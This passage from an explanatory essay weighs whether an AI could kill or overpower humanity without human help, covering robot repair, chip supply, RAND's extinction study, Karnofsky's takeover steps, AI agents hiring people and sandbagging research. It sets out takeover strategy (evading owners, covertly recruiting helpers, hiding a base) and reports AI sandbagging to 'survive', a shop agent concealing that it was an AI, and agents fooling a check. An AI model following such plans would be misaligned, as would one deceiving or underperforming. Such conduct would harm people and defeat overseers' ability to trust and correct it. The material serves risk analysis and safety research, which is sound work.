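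Figure's test also supports Cotra's view. Its robots succeeded in 56% of trials when their model had first learned from Index, the company's collection of human behaviour, and in 9% when it had not. This was the only difference, as the robots had the same bodies and the same training on the three chores. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, and no more than 1.9% of it concerned any one of the tested chores. Figure calls generalisation "a Data Problem" in *Introducing Index*.

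More data may continue to help. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest set eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement, and the company could closely forecast the reduction from the smaller sets. But a lower prediction error does not guarantee a proportionate rise in completed chores. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects used only about 1% of the computing power of leading AI models in other fields. The paper concludes that data is now the main constraint and that this could change quickly.

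Software seems to be the main obstacle for household chores like Figure's, while hands may well be the obstacle for delicate work by feel. The difference matters because a maker can replace poor software overnight. If Cotra is right, every robot of a model that was harmless when sold could become skilled through a remote update, which would leave people little time to react.

New robot hands can't be sent over a network the way software can. Figure introduced palm cameras and fingertip sensors only with a new robot, Figure 03, and has since destroyed most of its older Figure 02 robots. Factories would need time to build and deliver better hands, and customers and governments could watch this happen.

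### Which attacks need dexterity

The deadliest machines discussed so far hardly need hands. A car can crash and a drone can explode without gripping anything, and the Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days had a machine gun mounted on it. Even a clumsy humanoid could carry a bomb to a chosen spot. Figure 03 can lift 20 kilograms, although its top speed is 1.2 metres a second, slightly slower than most people walk.

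An attacker can also tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in a household robot. If ten robots each have a 37% chance of completing a 100-step sabotage job and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. Early failures might alert the defenders, but an attacker who struck everywhere at once could accept that risk.

Preparing drones for launch is harder. The results of *X2Real* suggest that general-purpose robots would struggle just to plug in the battery. A mistake with the explosive could destroy the robot and the remaining stock.

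People can remove much of this difficulty by redesigning the objects. Brooks describes how packaging makers and robot makers adapted to each other, so that soft parcels now suit robots with suction cups. The Figure 03 robot charges wirelessly and needs no plug. An army could build drones that recharge on a pad and take explosives in standard cartridges, to keep its soldiers out of danger. Simple machines could then do work that now takes human fingers, so robots' lack of dexterity protects people only while weapons are designed for human hands.

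*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* warns that robots could cause a catastrophe long before anyone had a robot army, for example by attacking world leaders or running a biological laboratory without people. Only the laboratory requires dexterity, since a drone can attack a leader without any. Laboratory machines already move liquids between trays, but people still load supplies, open awkward containers and clear jams.

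Controlling a population would also take less dexterity than it might seem. Searching a cluttered house or restraining someone without injury would be very hard for today's robots. Threatening people with a gun is much easier, and armed machines could force their prisoners to do the delicate work.

To operate entirely without people, machines would have to repair one another. Repair involves the work that robots do worst, such as loosening stuck screws, reconnecting cables and handling parts that have broken in unexpected ways. It would also take thousands of steps, with no person to finish the job when a robot could not.

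## Whether machines could keep running without people

The sceptic's fifth premise is that machines would eventually stop working without people, who supply their electricity, parts and chips. Repairing robots is only a small part of that work, which also includes mining copper, running power stations and making chips. An AI that meant to outlive humanity would need machines to do all of it.

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters, meaning AI that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Whether an AI meets this definition depends on what people have built and installed as well as on how clever the AI is. An AI that knew how to run a power station would not qualify until it had machines there to do the work.

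### What self-sufficient AI would need

The table lists what people do for AI today and how long existing supplies might last without them. The chip lifetime comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The other times are rough guesses.

| Need | What people do now | How long it might last without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply fuel, run power stations, mend lines | Days or weeks for most of a grid, decades for a solar panel |
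| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and chillers | Minutes without power, perhaps a year or more with it |
| Repair | Find faults and swap parts | Failures pile up from the first day |
| Spare parts | Make and deliver motors, gears, batteries and cables | Months or years, depending on stocks |
| Chips | Run some of the most complicated factories in the world | 5–7 years in use |
| Raw materials | Mine and refine quartz, copper and rare metals | Years, with scrap |

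Electricity would probably fail first. Many data centres have diesel generators for emergencies, but they typically store fuel for only a day or two.

Cotra's definition requires growth as well as survival. For a while, better software would allow growth by letting more copies of an AI run on the same chips. After that, machines would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power plants. They would also have to cope with shortages, their own pollution, and hazards such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. An AI that fell far short of this definition could still keep running for years.

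Cotra points out in a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that every big sector would still produce nothing if all its people were removed. She calls machines "adequate" in a sector once they could produce anything by themselves, however slowly. A factory where machines do 99% of the work fails this test if it can't produce anything without people doing the last 1%. Cotra expects AI to become adequate at AI research in the next couple of years and would not be very surprised if it already were. The production of AI, including its chips and power stations, would take longer because AI and robots would first have to spread through all of those industries.

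### How often the hardware fails

Companies train large AI models on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar figure for the cluster's network links. Even if each of the 100,000 links lasted five years (43,800 hours) on average, the first failure would probably come within half an hour.

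These failure rates are less serious than they sound. One failure every half hour among 100,000 GPUs means that each GPU fails about once in 5.7 years. Failures disrupt training because the GPUs work in step, so one fault can stop them all. A trained AI running as thousands of separate copies would lose only the copies on the faulty machines.

Software already deals with many faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, but the job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. Some failures need only a restart on the same hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), this resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Newer chips can be less reliable. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100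 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

Other faults have to be repaired by people. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If every failure were permanent and nobody repaired anything, 54–78% of the hardware would still work after a year, but only 5–30% after five years. The real decline would be slower because some faults are temporary. A data centre that still had power and cooling could therefore keep running for years without staff.

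Robots are probably much less durable, though there is little good evidence. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) notes that nobody has published multi-year data on how humanoids wear, since none has worked continuously for that long. Makers also don't like to disclose how many hours their robots run between unplanned interventions. 1X's NEO runs for about four hours on a charge. Apptronik's Apollo also uses four-hour batteries, but workers can swap them.

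The published trials are short or vague. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports "minimal hardware failures" over 1,250 hours but gives no failure rate. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. The company aimed for shifts in which no human had to pause or reset a robot, but it did not publish how often humans had to do so.

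*Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes six humanoids from the Chinese company AGIBOT that began a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November 2026. Four finished it. One of the other two could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop. Robots have done better in factories. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that another AGIBOT robot ran for 140 hours on an electronics line with a 99.9% success rate. It also reports that Digit humanoids, made by the American company Agility Robotics, have worked over 65,000 hours in total. Interesting Engineering estimates that about 75 Digits are in service, so the average is probably under 900 hours per robot, equivalent to about five weeks of nonstop work.

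People maintained all these robots and handled whatever the robots could not. Shaun Edwards, technology chief of the robotics company Plus One Robotics, argues in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (2026) that one person can supervise 50 or more robots, but human involvement "never hits zero". His company sells systems built around human supervisors, so he has an interest in this view. If he is right, a million robots would need up to 20,000 supervisors, plus people to repair them.

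### When repair takes up the whole fleet

Whether robots could maintain each other depends on M, the average number of hours a robot works before it fails, and r, the number of hours other robots must work to repair it. In each hour of work, a fleet of N robots has an average of N/M failures, which take N × r/M robot-hours to repair. The fleet therefore spends r/M of its working time on repairs. Robot makers do not publish the data needed to estimate M or r, so the figures below are invented.

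| Hours between failures (M) | Robot-hours per repair (r) | Share of time spent on repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | Almost the whole fleet is free for other work |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | Four-fifths of the fleet's time is free |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | One-fifth of the fleet's time is free |
| 40 | 60 | 150% | The fleet cannot keep up |

In the last case, broken robots pile up until none are working. A larger fleet would not help, because the number of failures grows with the number of robots.

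Clumsy robots make r larger. If only one repair attempt in four succeeds, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a 20-hour repair takes 80 hours on average. That alone moves the fleet from the second row of the table to the third. Figure's robots often failed even with towels and bedding, which are much easier to handle than a worn-out motor.

Better design could make r much smaller. If robots were modular, one could repair another's broken forearm just by unclipping it and attaching a new one, though something would still have to make the new forearm.

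### Parts that robots cannot make

Suppose that one failure in five requires a part that robots cannot make, such as a chip, and that warehouses and scrapped robots hold ten of these parts for every working robot. With a failure every 100 hours, each robot needs one such part every 500 hours, so its ten spares last 5,000 hours, or about 14 months at 12 hours of work a day. These figures are invented too, but they show that fast repairs alone cannot keep a fleet running once a necessary part runs out.

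The real parts come from a few places. Interesting Engineering reports that a typical full-size humanoid robot has 20 to 40 harmonic reducers, compact precision gears that let its joints move smoothly. One Japanese company makes an estimated 80–85% of the world's supply. China has about 90% of the capacity to process the magnets in the motors, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Without people, machines would have to run all these plants and the ships between them, or develop cruder substitutes.

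Plans for industry in space face the same problem. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised a plan for lunar factories that would gradually build more of their own equipment. The machines would need deliveries from Earth until the sixth generation, when they would make all their electronics locally.

### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

Cotra wrote in January that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never exist at 10–20%.

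Much of their disagreement concerns repair. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He also recalls that six years earlier, Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels, seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are partly to blame. Once a prototype has all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

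Cotra, who thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do, argues that once production of good robots is clearly doubling every year, forecasters should extend that trend, as they do for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he thinks durability is much harder to predict. He grants that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

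They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first. Lee is not sure that automating the work would be profitable. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure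 to build and run factories with fewer experts.

Cotra's point about profit is convincing for chip factories but less so for their thousands of suppliers. A company will spend billions to remove a bottleneck in chips, but hardly anyone has a reason to automate the workshop that makes one unusual valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. Lee expects that using specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and paying a person to do the rest will stay cheaper. If he is right, AI could keep depending on people for a long time because nobody would gain by automating the rest.

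Cotra guesses that AI systems today need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Makers shipped only about 13,000 to 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Interesting Engineering, and Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots, unlike software, are physical objects. Cotra would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would make his earlier if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were not very good.

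Lee's forecast fits the history of robots better. But Cotra expects AI to speed up the engineering, and if it does, that history will be a poor guide. She also sees a route that doesn't need humanoids, in which a very advanced AI directs laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology could take decades. Nobody has built anything like it, so the possibility is more a reason to be uncertain about the forecasts than evidence for an early date.

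### Whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself

AI Impacts concludes from this dependence that, for an AI in a society like the present one, "murdering all humans is suicide." The grid would fail, the GPUs would wear out, and nobody would be left who knew how to make new ones.

Even if an AI could learn these skills, the argument goes, it could not be sure of them without practice, so it would be risking its future on untested abilities. If it practised first, people might notice. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or force the right experts to work for it, but there are many of them, spread all over the world.

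An AI could practise running factories and power stations in the open, with its owners' encouragement, because companies are already trying to automate them and would welcome an AI that did it well. The idea that practice would be easy to spot is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

Another reply is that an AI would not need the whole world economy at first. If everyone died, they would leave behind billions of devices, hundreds of millions of cars and large numbers of solar panels, which commonly last 25 to 30 years. A few robots might use this salvage to keep running while they built more robots and, eventually, new factories. They could also use simpler methods than today's factories, which are designed to produce large quantities cheaply. For example, a machine that draws chip patterns with a beam of electrons is far slower than the best current equipment but might be easier to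 build.

Salvage could keep a small AI supplied with chips for a long time. Suppose the AI kept 1,000 GPUs running and stored another 99,000 as spares. If each running GPU lasted 5.7 years on average, the AI would use about 175 spares a year, and the stock would last more than 500 years. Stored electronics would deteriorate long before then, and fans and power supplies would fail too. But even 20 years would be a long time to learn to make simple chips.

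The robots are a bigger difficulty. If looking after the solar panels, computers and buildings takes the continuous work of U robots, and the fleet spends a share r/M of its time repairing itself, it needs at least U/(1 − r/M) robots. If U is 200, the fleet needs 250 robots when repairs take 20% of its time and 2,000 when they take 90%. If repairs take all its time, no number is enough. A fleet of a few hundred robots might therefore keep itself running if the robots were durable and good at repairs, but today's humanoids are probably neither.

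Robots made from old car parts would probably be less reliable and less precise than the robots that built them. Each generation would then spend more time on repairs, until the process stalled. A small group of robots could also lose its last skilled machine in a fire or a flood. Salvage makes the AI Impacts argument less certain, but an AI that cared about its future would still be safer waiting.

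Skynet does not wait, and its nuclear war presumably destroys many of the factories that could have supplied its machines.

### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. According to The Sociable's summary, the study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer, who led the study, said in Scientific American that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

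Researchers have examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but people live in too many places for these to reach everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers thought a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles. Far more powerful greenhouse gases might leave none, if an AI could get them produced on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

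The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last requirement closely matches the sceptic's fifth premise. It matters because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI would have to keep pursuing them with nobody left to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps even unintentionally.

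The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such dangers, criticised the study for considering only three methods and for concentrating on killing. A superintelligent AI might use a method the team had not thought of. It could also take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and then have unlimited time to cause extinction if that were still its goal. The critics cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered.

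The criticism about control is strong, because an AI in power could spend decades building the factories and robots it needed before killing anyone else. But Rotterdam also illustrates how much a conqueror depends on people. Germany had an army in the Netherlands, and Dutch officials and workers kept the country running during the occupation. The study's findings therefore apply more to an AI that attacks before it has such support than to one that takes power and waits.

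### An AI that errs or does not care to survive

Machines' dependence on people does little to prevent mass harm, because hijacked cars and drones would do their damage long before a shortage of parts stopped them. It does not rule out takeover either, since an AI could spare the people who ran its power stations and direct their work. Those people could strike or sabotage the equipment, which would give them some power over the AI. Cotra warns that this protection would shrink as AI came to need fewer people, because a few thousand willing or coerced helpers might then be enough.

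The premise that machines need people is strongest as an argument against extinction. As of late 2026, an AI that killed everyone would probably lose most of its electricity within weeks and would have little chance of ever making another advanced chip. An AI that understood this and had long-term goals would have a powerful reason not to kill everyone, at least until it had its own robots and factories.

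That reason would not stop an AI that misjudged its situation. It might overestimate how well its robots could repair each other, or assume that a power station would run unattended for years. Capable AI systems do misjudge their situations. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to fool a check that nobody was running.

Needing people to keep machines running would also not stop an AI that did not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this but argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. This is somewhat reassuring, but such an AI might still kill people because of a badly specified short task, or because a person told it to.

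Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would need to keep working long enough to finish killing everyone. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident", because each would take an immense and sustained effort. An AI that neglected its own survival would therefore usually break down while many people were still alive. The exceptions are weapons that keep working after the AI has stopped. An infectious disease spreads by itself, and the most powerful greenhouse gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years.

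## Whether an AI would need devices at all

The sceptic's sixth premise is that an AI could not get people to work for it and would have to work through devices. An AI with human help would escape most of the limits described so far, because people routinely do jobs that robots struggle with, such as plugging in a battery or replacing a worn-out motor.

The essay *Memetic Judo #2* compares the AI to a dictator, who could not invade another country alone either. Some of an AI's helpers might not know whom they were working for, while others might believe its promises, give in to blackmail or want to do harm themselves. The comparison is fair in that both would rely on others to act physically, but it understates the AI's difficulty. A dictator inherits an army and a police force whose members expect each other to obey, while an AI would have to build that kind of power from nothing.

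### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how an AI might do this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog. He assumes that AI systems are hostile and cooperate with each other, and asks whether they would win. Winning means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us, so his argument covers both takeover and extinction. Earlier writers had imagined an AI far cleverer than any person. Karnofsky assumes only one that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. His argument has five steps:

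1. The AI systems are numerous. Karnofsky supposes that training one takes 10³⁰ calculations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies working for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.
2. They earn money through research, programming and financial trading, and spend it on more computers, which run more copies.
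3. They find security flaws in the servers they run on. They can then appear to be working for their owners while doing something else.
4. They recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AI systems are in charge. The recruits rent servers and buy property in their own names.
5. They use that property as a base, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", where they can design weapons and build robots without anyone switching them off. Eventually it becomes too dangerous to attack, as many small countries are.

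He thinks keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. A single escaped AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find a few human allies, and then expand.

A reader of the Cold Takes essay objected to the first step, arguing that a company that had spent nearly all its money on training could not afford to run 300 million copies. The reply was that investors would pay for more computing once the system had proved its worth, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. The exact number also matters little, because even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would still be three million of them, more than all the active and reserve members of the American armed forces.

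The later steps are more doubtful. Copying software is easy, but a base needs land, electricity, chips and builders, and getting those takes time and leaves records.

### Ordinary weapons and a better strategist

Another version of the argument takes Stuxnet as its model instead of Skynet. Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing the technicians normal readings. On this view, moderately improved drones, robots, cyberattacks and biological weapons would be enough if a much better strategist directed them, and an AI would not need miraculous inventions such as microscopic robots.

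In one such scenario, an AI that advises a leading AI company secretly copies itself into competitors' systems. Rival countries then automate their economies and armies because each fears falling behind, and the AI reassures their leaders with lies until it is ready to attack. This could take 20 years. Automating the economy would be harder than killing people, because the AI would want to inherit industries that still worked.

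Supporters of this view point to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease gave a small force a decisive advantage. The conquest is an even better example of working through people. About a thousand Spaniards fought in the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that had their own quarrels with the Aztecs.

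Stuxnet is a limited precedent for this scenario. It fooled the technicians for months, but security researchers eventually found it, and Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges. An AI would have to fool many governments for years, so the argument depends on the AI being far more capable than any human strategist, an assumption Karnofsky's argument does not need.

### Hiring strangers online

AI agents have begun to hire people for physical work. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let them do so directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. The tasks the paper found on the site were mostly harmless, and included taking photographs, attending a meeting and surveying a school in Haiti.

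Finding willing people is easy. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings two weeks after the launch and counted 50,953 applications. The median pay was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings came through channels designed for software, though people can use them too. Some requesters wanted workers to create fraudulent accounts or impersonate someone, and the site had no filter to stop them.

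Few of the listed jobs appear to have been done. Only 37 of the listings carried the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and sent proof, but never received any money. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $5 an hour and got no requests. When he applied for jobs instead, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

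*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks at the end of May, almost half of which required physical action. More than half of the 779 had the status "cancelled". Requesters labelled as agents or bots posted only 72 tasks, under 20 names, and three-quarters of those 72 tasks involved physical action. The labels do not prove that an AI acted alone. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the agents usually work for a company or a developer.

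RentAHuman's early growth has also slowed. By its own count, the site had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, about 776,000 by July and 787,000 in December.

### An AI as shop manager

The company Andon Labs has gone further by giving AI agents whole businesses to run. Its agent Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at the company's café in Stockholm hired a barista after reading résumés and interviewing applicants by phone.

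Luna sometimes left out that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would put job candidates off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The omission matters more for a takeover because it means an AI has already misled people to recruit them, though only for jobs in a shop.

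Luna managed people less well than it recruited them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and forgotten it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and humans then reviewed and carried out the decision. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Stockholm agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

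Customers can take advantage of AI managers too. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine, also set up with Andon Labs' help, that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. It also links to a report from an SFGATE journalist who visited Luna's shop in September and found no customers and heavy losses.

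These experiments show that an AI can recruit people for physical work, but they are weak evidence that it could build Karnofsky's base. Andon Labs supplied the money and the lease, and it legally employs the shop's workers. The workers only had to agree to ordinary tasks such as selling candles. The failures may not last, however. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December a screen in the shop named the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2.

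### Cameras and earpieces

An AI that had taken over would need people to maintain its power stations and factories until it became self-sufficient. In her debate with Lee, Cotra imagined a thousand people doing unskilled physical work alongside millions of robots, handling whatever the robots could not. They would wear head-mounted cameras, and the AI would instruct them through earpieces. The AI would not have to win over the world's few experts on chip-making machines, because it would supply the expertise itself.

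Lee agreed that such a society was possible in theory, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, because the work that robots can't do is scattered around the world. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl through a narrow space to connect a cable. He added that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoid robots instead and replace the ones that broke down every week.

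Lee's estimate is more plausible for the near future. An earpiece can tell a worker which joint to weld, but it cannot give him a welder's skill. Lee also hoped that people would not put up with such a life. But tens of millions of miners, electricians and drivers already do this work for wages, many with little idea who ultimately owns the company, and an AI in power might only need them to continue.

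### Informers, traces and rivals

People who help an AI might change their minds or tell someone. Suppose each person who knows the real plan has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. Ten people would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for the year, a hundred would have a 37% chance, and a thousand would almost certainly fail.

An AI could reduce the risk of its helpers revealing its plot by telling them very little, as Ukraine's security service reportedly did with the lorry drivers in Operation Spiderweb. Someone who thinks she is renting a warehouse for an ordinary company has no plot to reveal. But she might still notice something odd, and she will not fight for the AI's cause if she doesn't know about it.

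Human recruiters already use strangers in this way. In March 2024 a British man working for Russia's Wagner group, with which he communicated over Telegram, organised an arson attack on a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. The attack succeeded, but the police caught him and several of the men he had recruited. They could not reach his contacts at Wagner. A hostile AI might likewise lose its helpers without being caught, though every arrest would give investigators more evidence.

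Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time. He argues that in revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. A reader replied that warning signs would also unite people against the AI, because an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, whereas a civil war divides people with competing interests. The reader admitted that humanity often fails to cooperate on global problems.

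Karnofsky answers the objection about traces by saying that people would officially own the base, and that its activity might look like a few traders renting servers. This is convincing for a small operation but less so for a large one. A site with 100,000 GPUs would draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Data centres of that size are no longer suspicious in themselves, but banks, builders and the electricity company would all deal with the owners. A weapons factory would be even harder to pass off as a trading firm.

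Governments and companies would also have their own AI systems. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the systems shared goals that conflicted with ours and cooperated against us. Another reader asked why the systems would cooperate, since even a slight difference in goals might set them against each other. The answer was that nobody knows, but systems developed in similar ways may well be more like each other than like people. This is the least convincing of the replies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but nearly all of them were copies of one model, so they are poor evidence about systems from rival companies or countries.

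### If the route through people works

The sixth premise is already false for small jobs, since an AI with a budget can pay to have a mural painted, but whether it holds for a takeover is unsettled. No AI is known to have recruited people who knew they were helping it against humanity, or to have kept a large scheme secret for years. RAND's extinction study lists the ability to persuade people among its four requirements, so an AI that couldn't do this might not succeed with devices either.

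If an AI did get people to help it, they would make up for most of the weaknesses described in the earlier premises. Drone crews who believed they were following their own commander's orders would keep charging batteries and attaching explosives, and technicians would keep repairing the servers. A sceptic could therefore be right about every vacuum, car and humanoid robot without having shown that takeover is implausible. The sceptic would also have to argue that too few people would help, or that others would stop those who did in time.

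People are in some ways a less reliable tool than machines, because a soldier, unlike a hijacked drone, can question an order. That may be why the AI systems in Karnofsky's argument use their human allies to acquire a base where they can build their own robots and weapons. His argument, like the Skynet picture, ends with an army of machines, but the AI systems buy or build most of them instead of hijacking them.

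## Whether dangerous capability could stay hidden

People can prepare for a hostile AI only if they notice that AI systems and machines have become dangerous. The sceptic expects them to notice, because progress shows up in tests and products. This expectation, the first half of the seventh premise, could be wrong for three unrelated reasons. An AI could do badly in tests on purpose. A clumsy robot's hardware could be capable of much more with better software. Equipment already in homes and power stations could contain flaws, or backdoors planted by intruders, that its owners don't know about.

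### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which, over a period of years, driverless lorries crash and a military drone kills civilians. Better software reduces the accidents, and people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sealed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and it attacks once it is strong enough to win.

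An AI with bad goals would have good reason to cooperate while people could still switch it off, so its good behaviour at that stage reveals little about its goals. Bostrom calls the point when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn, and he adds that the AI need not have planned it. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might serve him well for years, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in his brain. Earlier tests could not have exposed this plan because the AI had not yet thought of it.

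Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, distinguishes an AI that plays nice, showing its abilities but hiding its goals, from one that plays dumb by hiding its abilities. Bostrom suggests that an AI playing dumb might "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests". Only playing dumb directly threatens the sceptic's premise. If an AI ran a factory well while hiding its goals, everyone could see that machines could now run factories, though they might see no reason to worry.

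### Models that fail on purpose

AI models have already underperformed on purpose in experiments, a behaviour called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI ran the tests with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. Apollo Research found various covert behaviours, including sandbagging, in models from several companies. LLMBase's *OpenAI releases anti-scheming research results for AI models* describes a model that aimed to score no more than 50% on a test because "we want to survive as the model". It got four of the ten questions right. Researchers could tell this was deliberate because the model had written out its reasoning.

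OpenAI then trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions. In situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Part of this improvement may be misleading, because the training also made the models more likely to recognise tests. A model took more covert actions when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in use could "flip a switch" and start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

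A more skilful sandbagger might leave no written plan. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could detect one. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed under certain conditions, and the other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 working hours looking for the sandbaggers. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

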